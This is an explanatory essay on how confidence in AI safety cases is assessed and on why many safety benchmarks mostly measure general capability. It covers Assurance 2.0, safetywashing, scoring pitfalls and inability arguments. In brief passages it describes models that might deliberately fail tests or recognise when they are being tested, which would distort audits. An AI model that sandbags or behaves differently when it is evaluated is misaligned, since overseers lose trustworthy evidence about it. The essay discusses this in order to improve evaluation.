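These ideas are part of Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and judging assurance cases, which include safety cases. They want a case to be "indefeasible", meaning that its authors have dealt with doubts so thoroughly that no credible new information would change the decision. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) covers four approaches to this goal: logical soundness, probability, challenge by critics, and remaining risks.

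Assessors weigh the evidence at the bottom of the argument, where it directly supports a claim. If the evidence is strong enough, they accept the claim and treat it as a premise. Each step above that should be deductive as far as possible, so that the sub-claims guarantee the claim they support. This usually takes a side-claim, such as "these are all the hazards", which needs its own evidence. Critics then search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument. The developer has to answer each one, change the system or the argument, or show that the remaining risk is small enough to accept. Rushby lists an outside review of a Google DeepMind inability case among the method's applications.

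Good's formula is one of several that assessors can use. Another, from 1952, which Bloomfield and Rushby call popular, divides the difference between the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio by their sum. It gives 0.6 for the practical test, 0 for mathematics, 0.06 for the near-copy and −0.29 for biology. A third, from the economist John Maynard Keynes, compares the probability of the claim before and after the evidence. The formulas don't always rank evidence in the same order, but they tend to agree when it is strong. Bloomfield and Rushby see some value in trying more than one, because each requires a different judgement from assessors. To use Good's, they have to imagine that the claim is false and estimate how likely the same result would be, which people building a case for their own system may easily forget to do.

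In most cases, however, Bloomfield and Rushby don't advocate putting numbers into these formulas. In their 2020 manifesto, they recommend informal grades such as low, medium and high, and work through an example without estimating any probabilities. Testers need an oracle, a way to decide whether each output is correct. In the example, the evidence for an oracle's soundness is that it worked well on the previous version of the system. If the requirements have changed since then, and nobody knows more about how the oracle works, its record doesn't help to show whether it can judge the changed parts. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the evidence, which at first seems fairly strong, then has no value.

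Their 2022 report is slightly more favourable to formal measures. They prefer assessors to evaluate a specific measure, using numbers or grades, but require only a written justification that considers how far the evidence supports the claim or distinguishes it from other possible claims. Grades would be enough for the invented model. The practical test gives medium support, the near-copy little and mathematics none, while biology counts against the claim. But grades don't determine how much support is enough. As Barrett and colleagues point out, Bloomfield and Rushby give no threshold for sufficient weight, presumably because it depends on the system and what could go wrong. Each developer therefore has to set its own threshold, and readers can't check that decision unless the developer publishes it.

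### How confidence passes up an argument

A safety conclusion usually depends on many claims, so assessors also need a way to combine their confidence in each. Barrett and colleagues tried this on part of the cyber template, filling in hypothetical details. The claim they examined is that a developer can detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. It has three sub-claims:

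- The developer's monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day.
- The developer updates the safety case within five days of detection.
- The developer takes the model offline within one day of finding that the safety claim no longer holds.

Each sub-claim depends on a piece of evidence and a side-claim. For the shutdown, the evidence is a successful test of the emergency procedure, and the side-claim is that the test was realistic. Another side-claim is that the three activities follow each other without delay. The argument needs all three pieces of evidence and all four side-claims.

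If the parts are independent, confidence in the whole is the product of the confidence in each. To be 95% confident in the seven-day claim, a developer who is equally confident in every part needs about 99.3% confidence in each, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. With 95% confidence in each part, overall confidence would be 70%, and with 90% it would be 48%. Barrett and colleagues also tried lower figures, including 60% for the evidence that monitoring catches every attack in a day, and got an overall confidence of about 20%.

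These low figures come mainly from needing seven things to be true at once, rather than from assuming that the parts are independent. Barrett and colleagues doubt that assumption, since the same team and budget might be behind all three activities. They also applied a second method from Assurance 2.0, which adds up the doubt in each part and subtracts the total from 1. This gives a minimum confidence that holds however the parts depend on one another, but reaching 95% overall still requires about 99.3% for each part. At high levels of confidence, the two methods almost agree. A complete safety case has far more than seven parts, and 95% may be too low a target when the possible harm is catastrophic.

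Both methods can make a thorough safety case look weaker than a careless one, because adding any uncertain claim lowers the total. A developer who writes down an assumption gets a worse figure than one who relies on the same assumption without mentioning it.

Bloomfield and Rushby proposed both methods, but in December 2025 they stopped recommending them for general use. They explained that the confidence calculated for an argument's top claim is always very low and depends little on the argument's structure. In their new approach, the formula depends on how the sub-claims are related. They still consider multiplication correct for the seven-day claim, because its three activities form a chain and each estimate assumes that the earlier activities succeeded.

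The choice of formula greatly affects the result. The table shows each formula's result for a claim with three sub-claims, in which assessors have confidence of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80.

| How the sub-claims relate to the main claim | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|
| All are necessary, and nothing is known about how they depend on each other (minimum) | 0.55 |
| All are necessary and independent | 0.61 |
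| All are necessary, and each is more likely if the earlier ones hold | 0.76 |
| Each covers an equal share of the possible situations | 0.85 |
| Each supports the whole claim, but their support overlaps completely | 0.90 |
| Each supports the whole claim, and the doubts about them are independent | 0.997 |

The averaging method, which gives 0.85, is the easiest to misuse. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate a weighted version with a system that may face either of two hazards or both at once. Assessors are 90%, 95% and 80% confident that it can cope with these three situations, which carry 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk, so the weighted average is 90.5%. That figure is reasonable for the claim that the system will cope with whichever situation arises, but too high for the claim that it can cope with all three, which cannot be more probable than its least certain part, at 80%. Many AI safety claims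 likewise require every part to hold. In the cyber template, for example, the model must pose no unacceptable risk through either conventional or novel attacks, but strong evidence about conventional attacks would keep the average high even if the evidence about novel ones were weak.

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, who reviewed twelve methods for calculating confidence, raised a similar objection. If a claim has twenty sub-claims, nineteen well supported and one very doubtful, many methods still give a high total. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that in Assurance 2.0, assessors calculate confidence only after judging the argument logically sound, and the doubtful sub-claim would have kept it from passing. This is a good answer if assessors do check soundness first, but a reader who sees only the final percentage can't tell whether they did.

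### Arguments with several legs

The 0.997 in the table applies to independent lines of support. Engineers call an argument built from such lines "multi-legged", because each leg is meant to support the claim on its own. The safety case for Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power plant used two legs for its protection software, one based on the quality of the design process and one on direct evaluation of the finished system.

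A second leg of the argument is useful because more evidence of the same kind can reduce doubt only so far. Bloomfield and Littlewood show this with a protection system that handles 4,603 test demands without a failure. If the tests are representative of real use, this gives 99% confidence that the system fails less than once in a thousand demands. If the engineers are only 99% sure that the tests are representative, and cautiously treat the claim as false if the tests are not, their doubt roughly doubles, from 1% to 2%. Further successful tests can reduce the doubt that comes from the limited number of demands, but not the 1% that comes from assuming the tests are representative.

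The developer of the invented model would run into the same limit if it added a thousand questions to its practical test. It would know the model's score more precisely, but it would be no surer that the test resembles what a novice needs. A trial in which beginners attempt a harmless stand-in project, some with the model and some without, would help more because it depends on different assumptions.

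How much a second leg adds depends on what the legs share. Bloomfield and Littlewood call two legs independent if each alone gives 90% confidence and together they give 99%. They think such independence is unlikely in practice. As a warning, they cite research showing that physicists were overconfident about the accuracy of their measurements of constants such as the speed of light, even though many separate groups made these measurements over more than a century.

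*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) examines the dependence between legs in detail. One leg of its argument is testing, and the other is a mathematical proof that the software matches its specification. The legs look very different, but a wrong specification weakens both. The proof would then show only that the software matches the wrong specification, and the oracle that judges the tests would be more likely to be wrong too. In one reasonably plausible version of the paper's model, adding the proof cut the remaining doubt to a third. If the legs were independent and each gave 90% confidence, adding the second would cut it to a tenth.

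They also found that an entirely supportive second leg can sometimes lower confidence in the claim, though they take no position on whether this happens when real experts judge real systems. In AI testing, for example, a model that is excellent at expert biology might score exactly zero on the practical test and then again on a trial with novices. Both results favour the claim that the model can't help, but together they might make an assessor suspect that the testing software is broken or that the model is deliberately failing, and so trust both results less.

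AI developers have to look for weaknesses that their tests share. If a model can tell when it is being tested, that could distort the results of a capability test, a behavioural audit and an outside evaluation. Three reassuring results would then be much weaker evidence of safety than if the tests were independent.

### Are the probabilities too subjective to use?

People have to supply the numbers for all of these calculations. Nobody has measured how often a dangerous model would score low on the invented practical test, so the 0.2 is a judgement, and another assessor might say 0.4.

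Many people who work with assurance cases distrust such figures. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 practitioners. According to Barrett and colleagues, 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods, one had a positive view, and five had no opinion or were unclear. Some doubted that anyone could reliably reduce qualitative information to a single number. Another concern was how far to trust an assessment of confidence, since judging that seems to require a further assessment. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the methods they reviewed need more validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system.

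Numbers can also give a false sense of precision. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Engineers had serious concerns about how the rubber seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty.

The main reply is that leaving out the numbers doesn't remove the judgement. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) observe in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that people can rarely be certain of a claim about safety or reliability. Because much of the uncertainty comes from gaps in what people know about the system, the researchers expect expert judgement to keep an important role. A developer who writes that a model is "unlikely" to help a novice has also made a subjective estimate, and a vaguer one than a number would give. Before the Bay of Pigs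 invasion of Cuba in 1961, officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the invasion's failure. In *Certus*, Diemert and Weber (2025) try to get the benefits of both words and numbers. Their notation lets assessors describe their confidence in ordinary, deliberately vague words, each of which stands for a range of values. Assessors can also inspect the rules that combine them.

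Rough estimates can also show where an argument is weak. If one assessor of the invented model thinks a dangerous model would score low on the practical test 10% of the time and another thinks 40%, the first arrives at a final probability of 0.83 and the second at 0.55. Their disagreement comes down to this one estimate, which they can investigate, for example by giving the test to people or models already known to have the skill and counting how many score low. A disagreement about how likely the mathematics score was would not affect the final probability, as long as each assessor thinks that score is equally likely whether or not the model is dangerous.

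In their own attempt, Barrett and colleagues similarly found that credible numbers are hard to produce, but that estimating them can improve the safety case. In the seven-day claim, the evidence about monitoring had the lowest probability of any item. It also had an obvious defeater, since attackers try to avoid detection and sometimes exploit a weakness for a long time before anyone notices. More drills of the shutdown procedure would add little support to the claim while that doubt remained.

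They also tried to make the estimates reproducible by having GPT-4o-mini, a language model, simulate a panel of 50 experts who revise their forecasts over several rounds. The panel put the chance that aggregated scores miss real capabilities at 68%, give or take five points over ten runs. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, although the researchers chose the questions and call the approach experimental. The small spread between runs shows that the method is consistent, but 50 copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that 68% is right.

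For now, the figures are more useful for comparison than as absolute values. Barrett and colleagues report that Bloomfield and Rushby attach little significance to the absolute values their earlier methods produced, and would use them to compare versions of an argument or decide where more evidence would help most. An assessor of the invented model could reasonably say that the biology score weakened the claim more than the near-copy strengthened it. But the estimates are far too weak to support publishing 0.71 as the probability that the model is safe.

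## Safety benchmarks that mostly measure general ability

The invented model's mathematics score was easy to set aside because nobody calls a mathematics competition a safety test. A name like TruthfulQA or ETHICS makes it harder to notice that a benchmark (a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule) mostly measures general ability. If more capable models almost always score higher on a benchmark, a developer can improve the result just by training a bigger model.

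In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title word to mean presenting gains in ability as gains in safety, whether deliberately or not. They mention companies that want to look responsible and researchers who describe ordinary work as safety work to win grants. Other work passes as safety research mainly because a well-known safety team did it.

### How to calculate a capability correlation

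To find out how many safety benchmarks allow safetywashing, Ren and colleagues calculated a capability correlation for each one. This measures how closely models' scores on the benchmark correlate with a measure of their general ability.

1. They made a table of 26 chat models' scores on 12 ability benchmarks, which covered mathematics, medicine, common sense and other subjects. Each row was a model and each column a benchmark. They rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more just because its scores were more spread out.
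2. They found the table's first principal component, which is the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. A model's ability score is its total under those weights:

   ability score of model i = w₁Bᵢ₁ + w₂Bᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂Bᵢ₁₂

Here Bᵢⱼ is model i's rescaled score on benchmark j, and wⱼ is that benchmark's weight.
3. They ranked the models by ability score and by each safety benchmark, reversing scales where necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model. Then they calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the ability ranking and each safety ranking. It is 100% if the two rankings are identical, −100% if they are opposite, and near zero if they are unrelated.

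The single ability score captured 71% of the variation in the table, so reducing twelve benchmarks to one number lost fairly little information. Among the models with listed scores, it ranged from −7.56 for a tiny Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

For comparison, the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. The ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low.

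### What tracked ability in 2024

| Benchmark | What it tests | Capability correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in conversation | 79% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 78% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions such as loans | 33% |
| Human jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests under attack | −31% |
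| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −88% |

ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench had about the same correlation with general ability as the SAT has with the ACT. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, predicted their scores about equally well. A developer could therefore have reported progress on ethics, truthfulness and alignment in 2024 after only increasing training compute.

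More capable models looked safer on some benchmarks but did worse on those at the bottom of the table. They were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, and they knew more that could help someone build a weapon.

ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise what is right, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test examine what it tends to do. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge are more likely to correlate with general ability than tests of propensity. They also warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation, because plausible arguments had not reliably predicted which benchmarks correlated with ability.

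Two later projects found the same for propensity. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how models tend to behave when working as agents, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and the models' LMArena ratings, its measure of ability. LMArena ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. Under its earlier name, Chatbot Arena, it was one of the alignment benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined, with a capability correlation of 62%.

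Newer models do not always behave better. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The newer model misbehaved less often in five families and more often in four. The misbehavior rate rose most for Grok, by 22.8 percentage points, and GPT, by 14.9.

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of safety benchmarks often capture general ability. That share depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. They count GPQA as one because its creators designed it for experiments on how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Few people would read a GPQA score as a measure of how safe a model is, so a narrower list would probably have given a lower share. The correlations also date from 2024 and come from models that are now old, so anyone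 who relies on one of these benchmarks today should recalculate them.

### When the scoring formula causes the problem

Two ways of scoring the same answers can have very different capability correlations, as measures of calibration show. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 70% of the time when it says it is 70% confident. Researchers often score this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across language models. The correlation was 20% for root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which compares stated confidence only with how often the model is right at that level of confidence.

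Simple algebra explains the difference. If a model always states confidence c and is right a fraction a of the time, its Brier score is

(a − c)² + a(1 − a)

The Brier score is the sum of the squared calibration error and a second term that depends only on accuracy. If a model is already right more than half the time, the second term shrinks as its accuracy improves. For example, a model that always assigns 60% confidence to its answers and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that always assigns 90% and is right 90% of the time, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09. A developer who reported the lower score as an improvement in calibration would be reporting an improvement in accuracy. The Brier score is still useful for comparing calibration methods on a single model, where accuracy changes little.

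A formula can also reward a model that makes no judgement at all. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found this in R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of what AI agents did and labels each record safe or unsafe. The headline score, F1, combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the records labelled unsafe that really are unsafe, and recall is the share of the unsafe records that the model catches:

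F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Now take a model that answers "unsafe" every time. It catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its precision is simply p, the share of all records that are unsafe. Substituting these gives

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

In R-Judge, 301 of the 571 records are unsafe (p = 0.527), so labeling every record unsafe gives an F1 of 1.054 / 1.527, or 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. If 90% of the records were unsafe, labeling them all unsafe would score 0.95.

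OpenAI's o3-mini correctly cleared 97% of the safe records, the best result of any model, but it missed more of the unsafe ones. Its F1 was 0.702, barely above the score for always answering "unsafe". Balanced accuracy, which averages a model's success rates on safe and unsafe records, is 0.76 for o3-mini and 0.5 for always answering "unsafe", the same as guessing. Statisticians have long known about this weakness of F1, and Wang and colleagues recommend against reporting it alone when it matters that a model recognises safe behaviour.

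### Benchmarks that share a label but disagree

If several benchmarks measure bias, they should rank models in roughly the same order. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of ability and 39 of safety. They gave the same label to benchmarks whose makers described similar aims. The seven safety labels were refusal, over-refusal (turning down harmless requests), safety detection, bias, ethics, privacy and unsafe behaviour.

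The method adapts a 1959 proposal by the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske. Two tests of the same trait should agree with each other, and they should agree more than tests of different traits do. Desai and colleagues checked both conditions by comparing how the benchmarks ranked the models.

They first dropped eight benchmarks whose rankings they couldn't trust. Four were too easy to separate the best models from the middling ones. In the other four, scores depended heavily on the form of the answer. In one of these, bAbI, the instructions were to reply with a single word, but the correct answer to 52 of the 1,000 questions was a two-step route such as "west north". A model that followed the instructions got those questions wrong, and 47 of the 53 models missed all 52.

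On the remaining 48, benchmarks with the same ability label agreed well, but those with the same safety label often didn't. The average rank correlation was 0.29 lower for safety labels than for ability labels, and many pairs of refusal, safety-detection or bias benchmarks had correlations near or below zero. Two rival developers could therefore choose different bias benchmarks and each truthfully report that its own model was less biased.

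Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely correlated with ability benchmarks than with other kinds of safety benchmark, though the average difference was only 0.04. Some correlations were negative, as in the 2024 results for sycophancy and weapons knowledge. Reasoning benchmarks were about as closely correlated with knowledge benchmarks as with each other, so these two labels may not refer to separate abilities.

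Desai and colleagues also looked at answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they tested whether one underlying trait per model could predict which questions the model would get right on both, or whether each benchmark needed its own trait. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Separate traits improved the score by 0.032 for safety benchmarks with the same label and by 0.012 for ability benchmarks with the same label. These differences are small but consistent with the rankings.

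The way a benchmark is built also affects its results. In bias benchmarks, results on gender questions agreed far more with results on race questions in the same benchmark than with results on gender questions in another, by an average of 0.72. If the benchmarks measured gender bias and racial bias as such, results on gender questions should agree across benchmarks.

Desai and colleagues then tried to predict how well any two benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension or refusal would agree, based on whether the pair shared a concept and whether it shared a scoring format. The formats were multiple choice, exact match with a reference answer, and free response graded by another language model. Format was the stronger predictor, with a coefficient of 0.275 against 0.138 for concept. When they classified format only by whether a language model did the grading, its coefficient rose to 0.526 and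 concept no longer predicted agreement.

I put less weight on those coefficients than on the comparison of bias benchmarks, because the effect of format is hard to separate from the effect of concept in this test. Every benchmark in the set that was graded by a language model was a refusal benchmark, and only one refusal benchmark used another format, multiple choice. That exception suggests that format matters, because its ranking of models was more like those of other multiple-choice tests than those of other refusal tests.

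Desai and colleagues repeated their analyses separately for models released before October 2024 and for those released later, and eight of nine results held in both groups. The gap in agreement between ability and safety labels was wider among the newer models (0.38) than among the older ones (0.21).

### What BBQ accuracy measures

BBQ is a well-known benchmark for social bias. One of its questions is roughly "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The options are John, Maria and "not answerable".

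The correct answer is "not answerable", since the passage doesn't mention anyone's strength. A model that assumes men are stronger might choose John. But a model with no particular view about men and women might also choose him because it fails to notice the missing information. Better reasoning would fix the second model's mistake and raise its score without making it less biased.

BBQ also has disambiguated questions, in which the passage provides the answer. The passage might add that Maria lifts twice as much as John. These questions mostly test reading comprehension, and BBQ includes them as a contrast to the ambiguous ones. Ren and colleagues found a capability correlation of 77% for the disambiguated questions and −37% for the ambiguous ones. The accuracy figure that Desai and colleagues tested averages the two halves.

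A relabelling test compares how well the labels "reasoning" and "bias" fit BBQ accuracy. It takes the benchmark's average correlation with reasoning benchmarks, ignoring plus and minus signs, and subtracts its average correlation with the other bias benchmarks. A positive result means reasoning is the better fit. The result for BBQ accuracy was 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23).

Another bias benchmark, DecodingTrust-Fair, got 0.14 when tested against knowledge. It asks a model to predict from someone's race, sex, age and education whether they earn more than $50,000, and penalises differences in the predictions between groups. A model that knows more about real inequality may predict larger differences and get a worse score. However, OR-Bench, which measures over-refusal, fitted its own label much better than reasoning, knowledge or comprehension, so the test doesn't move every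 safety benchmark into an ability category.

A positive result is weaker evidence than it may seem. The other bias benchmarks hardly agree with one another, so even a perfect measure of bias might not agree with them. Desai and colleagues also didn't control for general ability, which may affect scores on many benchmarks. The case against BBQ accuracy is convincing mainly because we can see from the questions how better reasoning would raise the score.

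Developers who report a bias benchmark tend to choose BBQ accuracy. Desai and colleagues checked eleven commercial releases from April 2025 to March 2026. BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark reported for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one of two for Claude Opus 4.6. They list none for the other eight. When a new model scores higher on BBQ accuracy than its predecessor, a reader can't tell whether it has become fairer or just better at reading.

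Besides accuracy, BBQ has a bias score, which measures whether a model's wrong answers tend to match stereotypes or go against them. Suppose two models each get 80% of the ambiguous questions right. One divides its mistakes evenly between stereotyped and opposite answers, while the other's mistakes are all stereotyped answers. Their accuracy is identical, so only the bias score could show that the second model is biased.

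### Different rankings for AI agents

The disagreement extends to benchmarks for agents, whose mistakes may do more damage than a wrong answer. Besides R-Judge, Wang and colleagues ran AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, and InjecAgent, which tests whether it resists prompt injection. They had results on all three for 18 models released in 2024 and 2025. Here are the scores for four of those models, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is safer.

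| Model | AgentHarm | InjecAgent | R-Judge (share of safe records cleared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| o3-mini | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

Llama-3.1-8B came first of the 18 on AgentHarm, second to last on InjecAgent and last on this R-Judge measure. Its first place is hard to interpret because AgentHarm scores how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails gets the same credit as one that refuses. A small model can therefore look safe because it is incompetent, which is the reverse of safetywashing. A claim about what the model would do with better tools depends on whether it refused or failed.

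Its InjecAgent score of 0.32 is just as uncertain, because it covers only the 116 of 300 items on which the model gave usable output. The score would be 0.12 if every unusable output counted as a successful attack, and 0.74 if every one counted as safe.

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran 12 models on four agent benchmarks and found a similar lack of agreement between the benchmarks' rankings. Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.10, no more than chance would produce.

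Neither group had many models, and small samples can show patterns that arise by chance. With seven models, Wang and colleagues saw an apparent trade-off, in which models that did better on AgentHarm did worse at recognizing safe records in R-Judge as safe (correlation −0.64). With 18 models the correlation was +0.02, and leaving out one developer's models gave values from −0.22 to +0.39, depending on the developer. When they repeatedly drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

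Their adjustment for ability has the same weakness. After they accounted for scores on two knowledge tests, none of the three safety benchmarks had a detectable relation to success on ordinary customer-service tasks. But they estimate that, with 18 models, they could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more, so they could easily have missed a moderate one. The disagreement between rankings is better supported, because it is visible in the scores without estimating a correlation.

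### From a benchmark score to real harm

A benchmark could measure exactly what its makers intend and still be of little use for predicting how much harm a model will do. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks against the standards of safety engineering, which treats risk as a combination of a harm's likelihood and severity.

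Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed rely mainly or entirely on pass rates, which count a mild insult and detailed help with a crime as one failure each. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. Just 38% base their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard. Most (68%) test single exchanges instead of longer conversations, and 81% cover only risks that their makers had already identified. They coded the benchmarks by hand and say the exact counts are best read as indicating trends.

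Even a large improvement in a score is hard to interpret when the score hasn't been linked to real outcomes. Yu and colleagues point out that cutting a toxicity score from 0.48 to 0.23 doesn't necessarily halve users' exposure to harm, because nobody has established how the scale relates to exposure.

One proposal is to multiply a model's failure rate by how often people make the relevant kind of request. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. A collection of real chatbot conversations suggests that self-harm requests make up about 0.05% of use and hate or toxicity requests about 0.14%. Together, these figures imply about 1.1 self-harm failures and 6.9 hate or toxicity failures per 100,000 requests of all kinds. The second number is about six times the first, although the refusal rates differ by only 2.7 percentage points.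 A self-harm failure could still be much more serious, so a proper estimate would also need to include severity.

A model's potential harm also depends on how many people use it. In a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the "Good" standard in 12.5% of responses to the most serious suicide scenarios. Yu and colleagues nevertheless estimate about 14 times as much potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT than Claude. The estimate depends on rough assumptions about usage and doesn't count actual injuries.

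### What correlations can and can't settle

A result that correlates strongly with capability can still be relevant to some safety claims. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents, although they could do more harm if misused. If a developer claims that its model will rarely mislead patients by mistake, accuracy on medical questions is relevant evidence, even if it closely tracks general ability. The same score would be poor evidence that the developer had made the model more honest, or that the model would refuse to help a poisoner.

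Scores on dangerous-capability evaluations would be expected to track general ability closely. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and models that know more in general usually know more of this too. A low score can therefore support an inability argument, provided the model tried to answer correctly. When Desai and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, it refused 666 of 1,000 WMDP questions. They counted each refusal as a wrong answer, so the model could have scored at most 33% however much it knew.

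A low correlation with general ability doesn't guarantee that a safety measure is good either. Random scores would be unrelated to both ability and safety. In R-Judge, the share of safe records that a model correctly labels safe had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU, a broad knowledge test, while F1 had a correlation of 0.76. But a model could get a perfect score on the first measure by labeling every record safe, which would make it useless as a monitor.

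The correlation also depends on which models researchers include. Ren and colleagues compared tiny models with some of the best open ones of the time, and a wide range of ability tends to strengthen a correlation. Two leading models differ much less in ability, so ability may explain little of the difference in their safety scores. Wang and colleagues found large differences in safety between models with similar knowledge scores. In their own data, the correlation for R-Judge was 0.85 when they had tested only nine models and fell to 0.16 when they tested more.

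Benchmarks with the same label may disagree because some of them are faulty or because the label covers several things. Refusal and over-refusal benchmarks are the clearest example. Desai and colleagues found a correlation of −0.42 between good scores on the two, but both kinds of benchmark could be working perfectly, because models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyzed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that three separate abilities explained the results better than one or two. One was strictness in refusing, which was almost unrelated to another ability that links TruthfulQA with a benchmark called Do-Not-Answer.

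Averaging such benchmarks into one safety score would hide a change in any one of them. Even a single benchmark may measure several things. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) argues that before anyone reads a score on HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, as a measure of a model's tendency to refuse, they should check that there is a single such tendency and that it alone determines the model's answers.

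Two tests are more likely to agree when they target the same narrow behaviour. After adjusting for knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a test of whether models give in to jailbreaks. The correlation is based on only 19 models, so its 95% interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests score compliance with harmful requests, so the result supports using AgentHarm to measure such compliance, but not safety in general.

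## Claims that a model cannot cause harm or that safeguards prevent it

Developers base their most serious safety claims on tests of specific dangers, like the practical test for the invented model, not on general safety benchmarks. The hard part is showing from a score that the model is below the danger level.

### From a threat model to a conclusion

A complete inability argument has five steps.

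1. The developer writes a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm, what resources they have, and which obstacles normally stop them.
2. Testers build a test of one of those obstacles, such as working out why a laboratory procedure has failed.
3. The developer sets a threshold and explains why a model that scores below it could not get the person past the obstacle.
4. Testers elicit the model's best performance, so that a low score reflects a lack of ability.
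5. The developer compares the score with the threshold, leaves a margin in case users get more out of the model than the testers did, and draws a conclusion.

One failed test can be enough to rule out a danger if it covers an obstacle that nobody can get around. For example, a model that can't answer basic questions about viruses is unlikely to be much help to someone trying to grow one. A high score usually doesn't prove the danger, because the person may still fail at the practical work, but the developer can no longer use this argument for safety and needs another.

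On the Virology Capabilities Test, which includes questions about images, Anthropic considers a score notable if it at least matches the human expert average of 0.221. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. The test can therefore no longer support the claim that the model couldn't guide a beginner through making a weapon, though the score doesn't show that it could.

### Missing steps in the 2025 reports

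In the first half of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were all still arguing that at least some of their leading models lacked the ability to help cause harm with biological weapons. Outside critics complained that the companies published evaluation scores without explaining why those scores meant the models were safe.

OpenAI reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting for its model o3. It described the first as close to saturated. On the other three, o3 matched or clearly beat the human experts. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats, but had not yet reached that point. It didn't explain how it decided that the models fell short, or what test results would have changed its conclusion.

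Google DeepMind said that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet "consistently or completely" help people through the key bottleneck stages of making a weapon. It published scores on six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. It also mentioned open-ended testing by experts but gave no results from it. Because multiple-choice tests measure knowledge, the reader had to infer how the scores supported a claim about helping people through stages of a project.

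Anthropic published thresholds for many of its tests, but it mostly did not explain what crossing one would mean or which tests its conclusion depended on. It judged that Claude Sonnet 4 was below the level of concern and repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4. That comparison is weak support, because Anthropic had been unable to rule out dangerous capabilities in Opus 4, and a less capable model could still be dangerous.

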